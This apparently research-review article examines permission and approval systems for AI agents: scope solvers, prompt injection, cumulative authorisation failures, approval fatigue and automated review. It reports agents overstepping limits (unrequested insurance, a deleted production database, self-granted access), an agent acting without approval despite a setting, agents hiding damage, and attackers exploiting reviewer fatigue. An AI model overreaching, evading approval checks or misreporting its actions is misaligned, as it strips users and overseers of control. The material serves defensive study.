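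In MiniScope, the assistant lists the calls it plans to make, and a solver chooses the set of scopes that covers all of them and unlocks the fewest operations in total. Suppose the plan needs two calendar operations. One broad scope covers both but unlocks 12 operations, while two narrow scopes cover one each and unlock three and two. The solver picks the narrow pair, which unlocks five operations instead of 12. If Ana hasn't already granted those permissions, she can allow them once, for the session or permanently, or refuse.

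Zhu and colleagues also had language models make this selection. Commercial models found the smallest set in 70–83% of cases and open-source models in only 20–34%, which is a good reason to use a solver. But the agent still makes the plan. If the assistant plans to cancel Ana's return journey, MiniScope will work out the smallest permission needed to cancel it, and Ana has to notice that she never asked for the cancellation.

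### Constant prompts or hidden decisions

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) surveys 21 proposed systems that fit permissions to the individual user, including Progent and MiniScope. It classifies them by how a user specifies a policy, how the system derives its internal rules, and how it enforces those rules.

| Stage | Approaches, from least to most user control |
|---|---|
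| Specifying the policy | No user input; plain language; labels for private and public data; fixed choices such as "always", "once" and "never"; structured rules; any code the user writes |
| Deriving the rules | No use of the user's input; AI predicts them from the request or context; AI translates the user's policy; conventional software translates it; the system uses the policy exactly as written |
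| Enforcing the rules | The agent's own compliance; tools from other companies; a second model that judges actions; AI-written code for each request; AI-written code prepared in advance; conventional software; the user's decision each time |

About half the proposals try to spare users effort, about half use formal methods to make policies precise, and twelve enforce the policy deterministically, either with conventional software or by asking the user. None fully achieves all three aims. Only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later. None of the proposals includes a formal proof that its enforcement code works.

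Michael and Roesner also tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. ChatGPT's chat mode asked for approval of every action covered by a permission, and users could not give approval in advance. They found no permission settings in its agent mode, which controls a remote browser. In that mode, the agent opened Gmail without asking, which required permission in chat mode.

Other products could use automated review, in which a second model allows or blocks an agent's actions in place of a person. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, let users turn this review on or off, but only for all tools in a session at once. Claude was less transparent about automated review. It sometimes created an email draft without asking even when the tool was set to "Needs approval", and users could prevent this only by blocking the tool. Michael and Roesner reproduced the behaviour at least three times in June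 and July and reported it to Anthropic.

A draft does little harm, but someone who had picked that setting would reasonably expect to be asked. These products change often and their code is closed, so the details may already be out of date. Still, Ana would have a poor choice between answering a stream of prompts and letting a model decide by rules she can't see. The agents that had settings offered only fixed options, so she couldn't have written a rule such as "buy one ticket for up to $400".

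### The confused deputy

Suppose Ana has much better protection than that. Her assistant has its own identity and can only search trains, read her calendar and spend up to $400. It then opens a reseller's page that contains hidden instructions for AI agents, a technique known as prompt injection. If the instructions work, the assistant becomes a confused deputy, a program that someone else has tricked into misusing its authority. Its requests still pass the identity checks, because they do come from Ana's assistant and she did grant it access.

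Whether the permission system helps depends on what the attacker wants. The checkpoint blocks an attempt to send Ana's money to an unapproved account. It doesn't stop an attacker from making the assistant choose one operator's $390 train over a better one at $250, because that purchase fits the policy. Shi and colleagues say that Progent cannot prevent this kind of manipulation, in which an attacker promotes one valid option over another.

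A model's own resistance to such text therefore still matters, and it varies a lot. Mellafe Zuvic summarises a benchmark in which hostile text presented an unauthorised action as part of the user's task. On average, 15 flagship models attempted the action in 18.9% of trials, while 12 cheaper models, of the kind companies might use for high-volume work, attempted it in 60.3%. The attempts took place in a test environment, and some models in both groups did far worse than the flagship average.

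The checkpoint held up well against the calls it was designed to catch. In one test, an attacking model could read ScopeGate's reasons for each refusal and adjust its next attempt. ScopeGate refused all 29 of its unauthorised attempts. This result is encouraging, but the test was small, with only one attacker and 40 tries.

### Overreach within scope

An agent can also misuse its authority without any attacker. Suppose the assistant finds a suitable ticket for $360 and adds $25 of travel insurance because the site recommends it. The total is under $400, the money goes to the right company, and the scope covers purchases, but Ana never asked for insurance. Adding it is overreach, an action that goes beyond the assigned task whether or not the permissions allow it.

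The consequences can be much worse than an unwanted insurance policy. Bühler and colleagues cite a coding agent that had access to a production database, misunderstood the situation, and deleted the database during a freeze on changes.

Overreach is easier to stop when it goes beyond the agent's permissions. Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*, by the product developer Vivek Vuppala, describes a test of a company assistant that was supposed to file requests for access. A tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day. The assistant skipped the request and tried to grant access itself. Vuppala's solution is to give the assistant no credential that can grant access, so the application blocks the attempt whether it results from an attack or from the assistant trying to help.

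A narrower scope could deal with Ana's insurance in the same way. The booking site could treat tickets and extras as separate products and let the assistant buy only tickets. But then the assistant couldn't pay for a compulsory seat reservation, or for the bicycle space that Ana mentioned last week. In the experiments in *From Tool Connection to Execution Control*, strict permissions could similarly interfere with legitimate variations in a call. For this reason, *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends judging such systems by their false refusals and the work they create for users, as well as by the attacks they prevent.

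### Permitted steps with a forbidden result

Suppose Ana also tells the assistant to keep the details of her appointments private. It reads her calendar and finds a hospital visit. When it buys the ticket, it adds a note asking the train operator for flexibility because of the visit. The permissions allow it to read the calendar and to buy a ticket with a note, but together these steps reveal what she wanted to keep private. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* identifies this as a general limit of checking calls one by one, since such checks cannot spot sensitive content sent as an ordinary input to an authorised destination.

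Neither service is well placed to catch the problem, because the calendar service receives a normal read request and the booking site receives a normal purchase. A checkpoint that handles all of the assistant's calls could connect the two if it kept a history.

*Bounded Agents* (2026) proposes that an agent's scope should list sets of actions the agent may not combine, in addition to the permitted resources, types of action, and classes of data. A simple ban on reading the calendar and then writing to the booking site would make Ana's task impossible. *Bounded Agents* acknowledges that the proposal depends on how finely the system divides actions into types. If sending a note counted as a separate type of action, a rule could forbid the note and still allow the purchase, but it would also forbid a harmless note about a wheelchair.

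A permission system can let through an action that is allowed on its own but completes a forbidden workflow. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) calls this a cumulative authorisation failure. In its example, a user asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send an auditor only the summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file. The agent then asks the user to approve sending the file to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look fine, so a prompt that shows only this action gives the user no reason to refuse.

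Their alternative, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, uses a monitor that records the calls the agent actually makes and tracks which data went into each file. The approval prompt quotes the user's original restriction and shows both the exact action and that the file came from raw invoice rows, with links to the evidence. It doesn't label the action a violation, so the person still has to judge whether it is one.

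Hossain and colleagues tested this prompt against three others with 80 unpaid volunteers from social media, 20 for each version. Every volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them on unsafe requests.

| Prompt | Information | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact action | Also the tool's actual inputs | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
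| Chronological log | Also the original instruction and full history | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Consent ledger | Same facts as the log, organised around the result | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information, and the study can't rule out that organising that information into a ledger made no difference. After adjustment for differences between participants and scenarios, the rate of unsafe approvals was 7.9 percentage points lower with the ledger than with the log, with a 95% credible interval from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. The ledger did no better than the log on violations that depended on several linked steps, where volunteers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each. Even with the ledger, volunteers approved almost a quarter of all unsafe requests, though such requests were far more common in the test than they would normally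 be.

The monitor could also block calls by itself. Hossain and colleagues tested this with two small open models on simulated office tasks. The models carried out forbidden actions in 52 and 58 of 120 hostile runs without blocking, and in 6 and 7 with it. Each model also completed four fewer of its 120 legitimate runs with blocking on.

Detection depended heavily on a complete history. The full monitor detected 86.2% of cumulative violations, but only 20.0% when the researchers removed its memory of earlier steps. When some events were missing from the record, detection fell to 63.8%. The monitor blocks whatever it can't verify, so the gaps also stopped a lot of legitimate work, and the completion rate dropped to 76.7%. A monitor for Ana's assistant would need records from the calendar, the booking site and every system between them.

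### Tying permission to intent

Comparing the agent's actions with what Ana meant would flag both the insurance and the note about the hospital. Some researchers therefore want to tie permission to declared intent. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* describes one such system, PAuth, which derives narrow permissions from parts of a plain-language request. This works only if someone states the intent and a person or program compares each action with it.

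Ana is the obvious person to state it, but her request, "book me a train for under $400", doesn't mention insurance. She would have to foresee the assistant's mistakes to rule them out. Shi and colleagues concede that an ambiguous request can lead Progent to grant more permissions than the task needs. If Ana pastes a travel page with hidden instructions into her request, those instructions can also widen the permissions that the system derives.

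Letting the assistant state the intent would be circular, because it could declare that Ana needs travel insurance and buying some would then match the declaration. For similar reasons, Mellafe Zuvic objects to any policy that draws on a model's output, even a policy that a model drafted long before the task.

Progent's rules would fail that standard, since a model drafts them. Its main defence is that the model drafts the initial rules before it sees any untrusted text. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) takes the same approach with coding agents and sets an upper limit on the agent's permissions for the whole task before the agent reads any project files or tool output. This keeps attackers from influencing the first draft, but the model can still misunderstand what Ana wants. Mellafe Zuvic would have the company that operates the agent write the rules. That suits a shop, which knows which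 account should receive its payouts, but the company that operates Ana's assistant can't know whether she wants insurance.

Conventional software can easily check an agent's tool call against the user's intent once someone has turned that intent into exact values, such as a date, a price and a product. But it can't decide whether a train is "convenient". A second model could try, though it might also misunderstand or be fooled.

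Vuppala's design in Biometric Update requires the person to confirm exact values. When an employee says "get me access", the system records the agent, her account, the dashboard and the one permitted action, filing a single request for viewing access. She confirms that record, and any change requires a new confirmation. The agent must not be able to press the approve button itself, so a risky request may require a passkey or a biometric check.

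The booking site could ask Ana to approve the 2:05 p.m. train on Thursday, one seat, $360 and no extras, and then refuse to charge for anything else. That would stop the insurance, but Ana would be approving the particular train herself and the assistant would only search. If she wants the assistant to choose, she has to confirm something looser, such as one ticket for Thursday with no extras, and accept any train that fits.

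## Does approving each action give a person control?

If Ana's assistant had to show her an approval prompt before every action, it couldn't buy a ticket or change her calendar without her agreement. That would give her a lot of control if she could tell from each prompt whether the action was a bad idea, and if she read the hundredth prompt as carefully as the first. There is reason to doubt both, though most of the evidence comes from coding agents, which request approval far more often than a travel assistant would.

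Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people click "approve" so often that they stop looking closely at what they are approving.

### What a 97% approval rate means

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). Anthropic thinks this suggests that many users are clicking by reflex. They may be, but the rate alone can't show it. Suppose 3 requests in every 100 deserve a refusal. A developer who studied every request and caught all three would approve 97%, and so would one who refused three at random. To tell them apart, we would need to know which requests deserved a refusal. There may be few such requests. Anthropic accepts that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, and very few of the tool calls in its earlier data appeared irreversible.

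Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, however, so they don't approve everything they see. But a plan contains more to disagree with than a single command does. A developer might reject a plan because she prefers a different design, and asking for another takes little effort. She has no such reason to reject a command that lists the files in a folder. The gap between 3% and 39% therefore doesn't measure how many bad commands users approve, though it does suggest that people use their judgement more when they can see where the work is going.

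*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) from coding agents. They were reviewing finished work, not single actions, but it raises the same question. Their approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of their reviews to 42.4% in the last tenth, and their comments on the code fell by 22%. The agents' changes hadn't become smaller, and approval of changes written by humans in the same projects fell over roughly the same months, so the reviewers weren't just getting more lenient with everyone.

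Yu and colleagues think habit explains this better than justified trust, because a reviewer who had learned to trust the agents would approve more but inspect as closely as before. That inference is shaky because a reviewer who finds fewer faults will also write fewer comments, however carefully she reads. The agents received updates during the study, and the researchers acknowledge that they had no direct measure of whether the code improved.

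The 97% also covers only prompts that people still see. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have turned on the mode that bypasses permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which are typed instructions to the computer's operating system. A quarter of interactive sessions start in bypass mode. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of those rules allow any program written in a language such as Python to run, which in practice allows almost anything.

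### One dangerous command among many

Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study to find out whether people catch dangerous requests. The testers worked in a test environment and knew that the vendor was evaluating them, but not what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. None of these commands ran. Anthropic compared the testers' decisions with those of a second model doing automated review.

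| | Automated review blocked it | Automated review allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 (89.0%) | 116 | 1,053 |

Anthropic published the 6, the 800 and the two blocking totals, and the other figures are calculated from these by subtraction. On these numbers, if the testers had checked whatever automated review let through, they would have caught only six more commands out of 116.

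Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. Approval fatigue may well explain the drop, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. If people who click quickly get through more prompts, they would make up a larger share of the group that reached 50, and fatigue wouldn't account for the whole drop. Anthropic doesn't report how many testers were in each group.

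Fatigue can't fully explain the approvals, since about five in six testers approved the dangerous command even when it came early. Either they weren't reading closely from the start, or they read the command and didn't see the danger, or they saw it and didn't care.

The participants had some reason not to care, because the code wasn't theirs, the environment existed only for the study, and a wiped folder would not have harmed them. A developer whose company's database was at risk might check more carefully. The vendor's client was also testing its own product, and it published the result in its announcement that the product would be the default.

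The biggest gap is that the experiment reports results only for dangerous commands, so a useless reviewer that blocked everything would score 100%. To compare the testers' judgement with that of automated review, we also need to know how often each blocked a safe command. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* relays figures from an earlier Anthropic benchmark, in which automated review wrongly blocked 0.4% of actions in real traffic and missed 17% of real cases where an agent had gone too far. Automated review therefore probably doesn't block indiscriminately, but those figures come from a different test and can't replace the rates missing from this one.

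Anthropic also studied real work, where mistakes could do damage. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged and had a model grade the harm in each. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automated review, where serious meant at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database. This is consistent with the experiment, but the users weren't randomly assigned to a mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems.

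I would therefore be wary of the exact size of the gap between 13.6% and 89%.

 The low human figure is harder to dismiss, because the commands were clearly dangerous and the testers knew that someone was assessing their work.

### How developers decide

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners about permission requests and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, a third said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. Some look mainly at one detail, such as the file named in the request.

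Most people seem to rely on a few shortcuts. They look harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges (76.6%) and at requests they didn't expect (63.6%). Nearly everyone (98.1%) is more willing to grant read-only access, and 67.3% are less likely to approve something that doesn't fit the task. By these rules, Ana would approve a request to read her calendar but pause over a purchase, which is reasonable. The shortcuts fail when a harmful action looks routine, as in Hossain and colleagues' example of a request to send an innocently named file to an approved auditor.

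A third of the respondents also said they had become less careful over time, and Salerno and colleagues suspect the true share is higher. One interviewee stopped caring once the requests started to look alike. Another, who had three hours to deliver something, said "I'm not going to read anything". A third interviewee complained that clicking every ten seconds defeats the point of using an agent to go faster.

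People may overrate their own attention. Nearly half of these respondents say they read requests carefully, yet only 13.6% of Anthropic's testers stopped a dangerous command. The two groups differ in many ways, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Salerno and colleagues also cite *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), a simulation with 113 participants in which most of the AI agents' overreach had explicit human approval.

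Developers who review code carefully seem nearly as likely as others to approve an agent's actions without looking closely. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% often approved at least one of seven kinds of action without close review. The share was 61% among those who carefully review most or all of the code that agents write and 67% among the rest, a difference that could easily be chance. Careful code review can't make up for a careless approval, because an agent's action can do damage that never shows up in the code, for example by exposing a password.

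In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to say they often approved something without close review (70%, compared with 43% of the others). The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which could have affected both how many problems they heard about and how many requests they approved. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy also tended to approve more without close review. If that holds generally, the people who delegate the most review prompts the least closely. The survey relied on volunteers' accounts of their own habits, though, and can't establish cause and effect.

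### Why repeated approval is not a preference

Some proposed permission systems use a person's past decisions to predict future ones. Suppose Ana approves 20 train tickets in a row, each time on her way into a meeting. Such a system might predict that she would accept any fare under $400 and start to buy tickets without her approval. But she may have approved them because she was in a hurry, or because each of those trains happened to suit her. Salerno and colleagues argue that repeated approval can reflect fatigue and deadlines, so a system shouldn't treat it as evidence that the person wants the same decision made for them in future.

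A person can also answer the same request differently depending on the setting. In the survey, 82.2% of respondents were more likely to grant permission when the agent worked in an isolated environment, and 30.8% were more careful at work than on personal projects. A developer who lets an agent delete a folder in a disposable test environment hasn't agreed to let it delete one on her employer's server.

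Refusals can be just as ambiguous. One interviewee turned down several requests from Codex while debugging. After a while, the agent stopped asking and tried another approach, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it respected the limits behind those refusals. Refusing to let an agent open a password file might mean "not that file" or "don't do anything that needs my password". Salerno and colleagues want tools to let people specify which they mean.

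### Damage to files

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examines failures of these safeguards, using 290 public reports of agents misusing access to files from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, and the rest described demonstrated attacks or flaws that hadn't yet caused damage.

Failures of user review contributed to 105 of the reports. In 80 of those, the action was approved automatically and nobody saw a prompt. An uninformative prompt played a part in 31, and some reports involved both. Zhong and colleagues still blame the prompts for much of the problem, because people turn them off to avoid answering hundreds in a session. One user of the coding tool Cursor disabled its delete protection so that the agent could clear out duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

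Uninformative prompts are a different problem, because reading them more carefully would not help. A request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code is in that script. A developer might also approve an ordinary build command without knowing that one of the project's components is malicious and will read her login key. She could not have known this from the prompt, which also makes it harder to blame her.

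She can't count on the agent to tell her afterwards, either. In 68% of the cases where the reports described the agent's reaction, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. In 40% of the cases where they described the prospects of recovery, at least some of the loss was permanent.

We can't use public reports to estimate how often approval fails, because people post when an agent wipes their drive but rarely when an approval prompt prevents it.

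### When fewer prompts catch more

If a reviewer's attention runs out, asking them to approve every action could be less safe than asking about only some. Turan (2026) models this trade-off in *Oversight Has a Capacity*. In the model, a filter gives each action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions below a chosen threshold run without a prompt, and a person reviews the rest. A low threshold lets fewer dangerous actions run unseen but produces more prompts, which tire the reviewer.

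The model expresses the reviewer's reliability, meaning the chance of catching a dangerous action, as

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

where ℓ is the number of reviews so far and C is the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first 25 reviews. The chance falls to 90% at the 30th review and 50% at the 50th, and it stays at 20% from the 65th onwards.

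Turan applied this to 125 coding-agent actions, mostly scored by a language model, and tried different thresholds.

| Reviewer's capacity | Share of actions shown at the best threshold | Dangerous actions that get through at that threshold | Dangerous actions that get through if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

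Showing the reviewer every action was worse in each case. An attacker could exploit this by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. In a simulation with 50 harmless actions, the attack succeeded 40% of the time against a filter that showed the reviewer 88% of routine actions. It never succeeded against a filter that showed 26%, although that filter also began to fail at about 100 harmless actions.

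No human reviewer took part in the study. The action scores are real, but the fatigue curve is an assumption, and Turan is clear that the main result follows directly from it. The percentages don't carry over to ordinary work either. Turan labeled 83 of the 125 actions dangerous enough to need approval or blocking, so it isn't surprising that the best filter still showed the simulated reviewer about two-thirds of all the actions.

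A rough calculation with the rates from Anthropic's experiment illustrates what happens when harmful actions are rare. Suppose an agent takes 200 actions, 2 of which are harmful and equally likely to come at any point.

- **The person sees all 200.** A quarter of the harmful actions fall among the first 50, where she catches 17%, and she catches 5% of the rest. On average, she catches 2 × (0.25 × 0.17 + 0.75 × 0.05) = 0.16 harmful actions.
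- **A filter shows her 20, including 90% of the harmful ones.** She never reaches the 50th prompt, so she catches 2 × 0.9 × 0.17 = 0.31.

She catches nearly twice as many with a tenth of the prompts. This assumes that the testers' rates apply to her, that her attention drops suddenly after 50 prompts, and that whatever the filter hides runs unchecked. It also assumes, probably too pessimistically, that she is no more alert when a larger share of her prompts are harmful.

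On these numbers, the filter only has to show her 47% of the harmful actions to do better than showing her everything. But this advantage depends entirely on fatigue. If she caught 17% of the harmful actions throughout, she would catch 0.34 on average by reviewing all 200 actions, slightly more than with the filter.

In either case, she misses most of the harmful actions. Even with the filter, about 1.7 of the 2 go through. If a better prompt raised her catch rate from 17% to 50%, she would catch 0.9 of the 2, a much bigger gain than the filter alone gives her.

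### Prompts that people can judge

One way to raise the catch rate is to show what an action will do, so that Ana sees the 5 a.m. departure before she approves the ticket. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who inspect diffs, which show exactly what changed in a file, were less likely to approve four kinds of sensitive action without close review. These included destructive commands and access to secrets.

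Fuller prompts take more effort to review. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, participants who saw the consent ledger rated their workload at 43.0 on a standard scale, compared with 27.3 for those who saw a conventional prompt. At the ledger's median of 33 seconds per decision, 200 prompts would take nearly two hours and 20 would take 11 minutes. Detailed prompts are therefore realistic only in small numbers. Hossain and colleagues also warn that people may come to trust the summary itself, and they haven't yet tested whether reviewers would notice an incorrect summary.

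Another way is to make more actions reversible, so that fewer need approval beforehand. Salerno and colleagues suggest that prompts should show whether and how an action can be undone, and ask for extra confirmation when it can't. Zhong and colleagues go further with YoloFS, a file system that keeps an agent's changes apart from the real files. The agent works as if the changes had happened, and can inspect and undo the effects of each command. At the end, the user sees everything the agent added, changed or deleted, and decides whether to make it permanent, a decision the agent can't make itself.

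Agents using YoloFS noticed and undid the damage in 8 of 11 test tasks with hidden harmful side effects. In the other 3, the changes were still waiting for the user, who could reject them. On 112 routine tasks, the agents succeeded as often as they did without YoloFS, and users had to respond less often.

Undo can't reverse an agent's reading of a password, so YoloFS still requires the user's approval before sensitive reads. Its undo also covers only files. A booking site could offer Ana something similar by holding a seat for an hour before charging her, but nobody can recall an email that has already reached her boss. A final review also works only if the person can manage it. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 69% of respondents agreed that line-by-line review can't keep up with the code that agents produce.

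A third option is to ask the person to approve the plan. This fits the problems developers report. When Wu and colleagues asked developers why they step in, 65% said the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and 54% said it had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach. Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. A person can often spot a misunderstanding in a plan, even though each command that follows from it may look fine.

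For a long task, approval at the start may not be enough, and approval at the end may come too late because an early mistake can spoil all the later work. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) describes confirmation at the end as the dominant approach in current systems. According to Salerno and colleagues, the study's 48 participants preferred to confirm at points during the task.

An agent can also depart from a plan after the person has approved it. Suppose Ana agrees to a refundable ticket on a train that arrives before 10 a.m., with no extras. The assistant can buy such a ticket without asking again. If only non-refundable tickets are left, it should ask her what to do, and that prompt would be worth reading because she would rarely see one.

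## Can the decision be made in advance, or by a second model?

Ana could avoid many prompts by setting standing rules that allow a class of actions, forbid it, or make the assistant ask every time. She could also let a second model make most decisions and review only those it leaves to her. Either would save her attention for the decisions that need it. She might also be stricter when writing a rule than when answering a prompt, because the assistant hasn't yet shown her an offer.

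### Three ways to supervise the same day

Ting Yan tested both ideas in August 2026 in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, with 113 US residents who worked outside the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a scripted day of email, a trip to the airport and some tidying up. The assistant attempted 18 actions. Eleven were part of the day's tasks, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach: calling the airport, adding $12 travel insurance, buying a $25 lounge pass, deleting an old work timesheet, posting publicly about the trip, and reading the participant's bank transactions and private messages.

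One group allowed or denied each action themselves. A second group had automated review, in which Claude Sonnet 5 had judged each action before the study, letting eight run and referring ten to the person. The third group began by choosing "do it automatically", "ask me first" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five routine actions, such as adding the trip to a calendar, fitted none of these kinds and ran automatically.

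| | Approval of every action | Automated review plus prompts | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach prompts approved | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Time spent deciding, including setting rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

The people with standing rules blocked the least overreach. After statistical adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less of it than the people who saw every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than the people with automated review (3.2 to 25.8). The second difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so it could be chance. Most of the required actions went ahead under all three designs. The rules reduced the number of prompts but didn't reliably save time, though someone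 who kept the same rules for months would only have to set them once.

The figure for automated review needs careful interpretation, because the model in this study could only allow an action or refer it to the person. It referred all seven overreach actions, so people made every decision to block one. If it had blocked everything it referred, it would have stopped all the overreach, but also the ride to the airport and two harmless deletions, all three of which the tasks required.

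### Rules that say "ask"

Participants chose "ask me first" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "do it automatically" for 10. Each of the 35 participants faced seven overreach actions, 245 in total. The "ask me first" rules turned 199 of these into prompts, and participants approved 133. Another 15 ran automatically, and "never" rules blocked 31.

So the rules mostly postponed the decision. The delay alone wouldn't have left this group worse off than the first. If they had approved prompts at the first group's rate of 40.3%, they would have blocked about 61% of the overreach, slightly more than the first group did.

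Part of the difference could come from who saw the prompts. Someone who never wants an agent to read her messages could choose "never" and not see the prompt, leaving more permissive people to answer it. But this can't explain the whole difference. For spending, 31 of the 35 chose "ask", and 19 of them approved the travel insurance. Even if the other four would all have refused, the rate would be 54%, compared with 35% in the first group. Perhaps people who had just written a rule felt they had already dealt with the risk, but Yan didn't collect their reasons. Participants reported high control under all three designs.

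Some of these approvals weren't mistakes. In the first group, 88% allowed the call to the airport, and many may have been glad of it. The study counts an action as overreach if the task didn't require it, so a person who is happy to buy the insurance still counts as failing to block it. Approvals that contradict a person's earlier answers are more worrying. Before the simulation, participants answered questions about similar actions. In 56 cases, someone who had answered "never" later got a prompt for that kind of overreach, and in 24 of those cases they approved it.

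For private information, "never" would have been the best rule, since every action of that kind was overreach. Only 10 of the 35 people chose it. They didn't know what would come up that day, though, and a "never" rule for spending would have blocked the ride to the airport as well as the lounge pass. With categories this broad, "ask" was a reasonable choice. Yan suggests that software could help people write narrower rules. For instance, if Ana kept approving messages to the same colleague, the software could propose a rule for that colleague, which would take effect only if Ana confirmed it.

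The study was also a simulation that lasted about 11 minutes, with no real money or messages at stake. Of the 35 people with standing rules, 19 were added after random assignment had ended, because that group was smaller than the others. Among the randomly assigned people, the gap between standing rules and approval of every action was somewhat larger, at 25.0 points, but only 16 of them had standing rules.

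### Why these participants refused more often

All three groups did much better than the professional testers in Anthropic's experiment, who blocked 13.6% of dangerous commands. They did this without refusing everything. The people who saw every action still allowed 94.1% of the required ones.

Plain descriptions probably explain a lot of the difference. Anyone can tell from "Read your private messages" what is about to happen, whereas a tester had to work out what a shell command would do. Yan also told participants that their job was to supervise the assistant, while Anthropic's testers had signed up for a coding study. Nobody in Yan's study saw more than 18 prompts, so they had little time to get tired of them.

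Overreach was also common, at 7 actions in 18, compared with a single dangerous command in a whole coding session. Someone who has just refused a lounge pass has good reason to check the next request closely. Within Yan's study, however, people didn't refuse overreach more often when it made up a higher share of the prompts. Its share was 70% under automated review and 39% under approval of every action, yet people approved slightly more of it under automated review. Both shares are far higher than anyone is likely to meet in ordinary use, so the 59.6% figure probably makes people look more vigilant than they would be there.

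### Rules that allow too much

Developers who use Claude Code tend to make the opposite mistake. About half of its command-line users have written rules for shell commands, and these rules are often very broad. Anthropic reports that 5% let Claude Code run any command and another 43% let it run any program in a language such as Python. It isn't clear whether those are shares of all users or only of users with rules, but either way, at least about half of the people who wrote a rule had approved almost everything in advance. The share of users with a shell rule was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks.

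Timing may explain why the two groups erred in opposite directions. Yan's participants wrote their rules before they had seen any prompts from the assistant, whereas a developer can write a rule mid-session, when she mainly wants the prompts to stop.

A rule can also fail because the software applies it to the wrong tools. "Never delete anything" works only if the software can identify which tools delete things, and their names don't always make that obvious. Yan built a classifier in which Claude Sonnet 5 reads a tool's name, description and input format and labels its consequences. Three people labelled 120 tools for comparison, including some deliberately ambiguous ones. Yan used 20 to refine the classifier's instructions and tested it on the other 100. It matched the people's main label for 90% of those tools and their full set of labels for 69%.

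To see what such errors would do, Yan simulated a "never" rule for each kind of action. The classifier failed to stop 14% of the tools that the rule should have covered and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Turning uncertain cases into prompts reduced the misses to 11% but raised unnecessary interruptions to 7%. When the classifier labelled ten difficult tools ten times each, five got different action labels across runs.

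These errors occurred with honest tool descriptions. Yan didn't test dishonest ones, such as a malicious developer describing a tool that deletes files as one that organises them. The 113 participants never encountered these errors because the study fixed the labels beforehand, so "never" rules might protect people less well in a real product than they did in the study.

### Automated review in Claude Code

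In August 2026, Anthropic made automated review ("auto mode") the default in Claude Code for individual and team subscribers. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), it is the starting mode on every plan from version 2.1.283. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that most of its Claude apps would get the same default the following week, which extends it to many people who have never used a command line.

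Anthropic's engineering account and Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* describe roughly this sequence:

1. Standing rules come first. Claude Code blocks anything that a "deny" rule covers and asks the user about anything that an explicit "ask" rule covers.
2. It runs actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, and edits to files inside the project folder. Narrow "allow" rules also apply here.
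3. It sends everything else, including shell commands and web requests, to a second model, which gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking.
4. If the quick check flags the action, the model looks again, reasons about it and makes the final decision.
5. If the answer is still no, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If no user is present, it stops.

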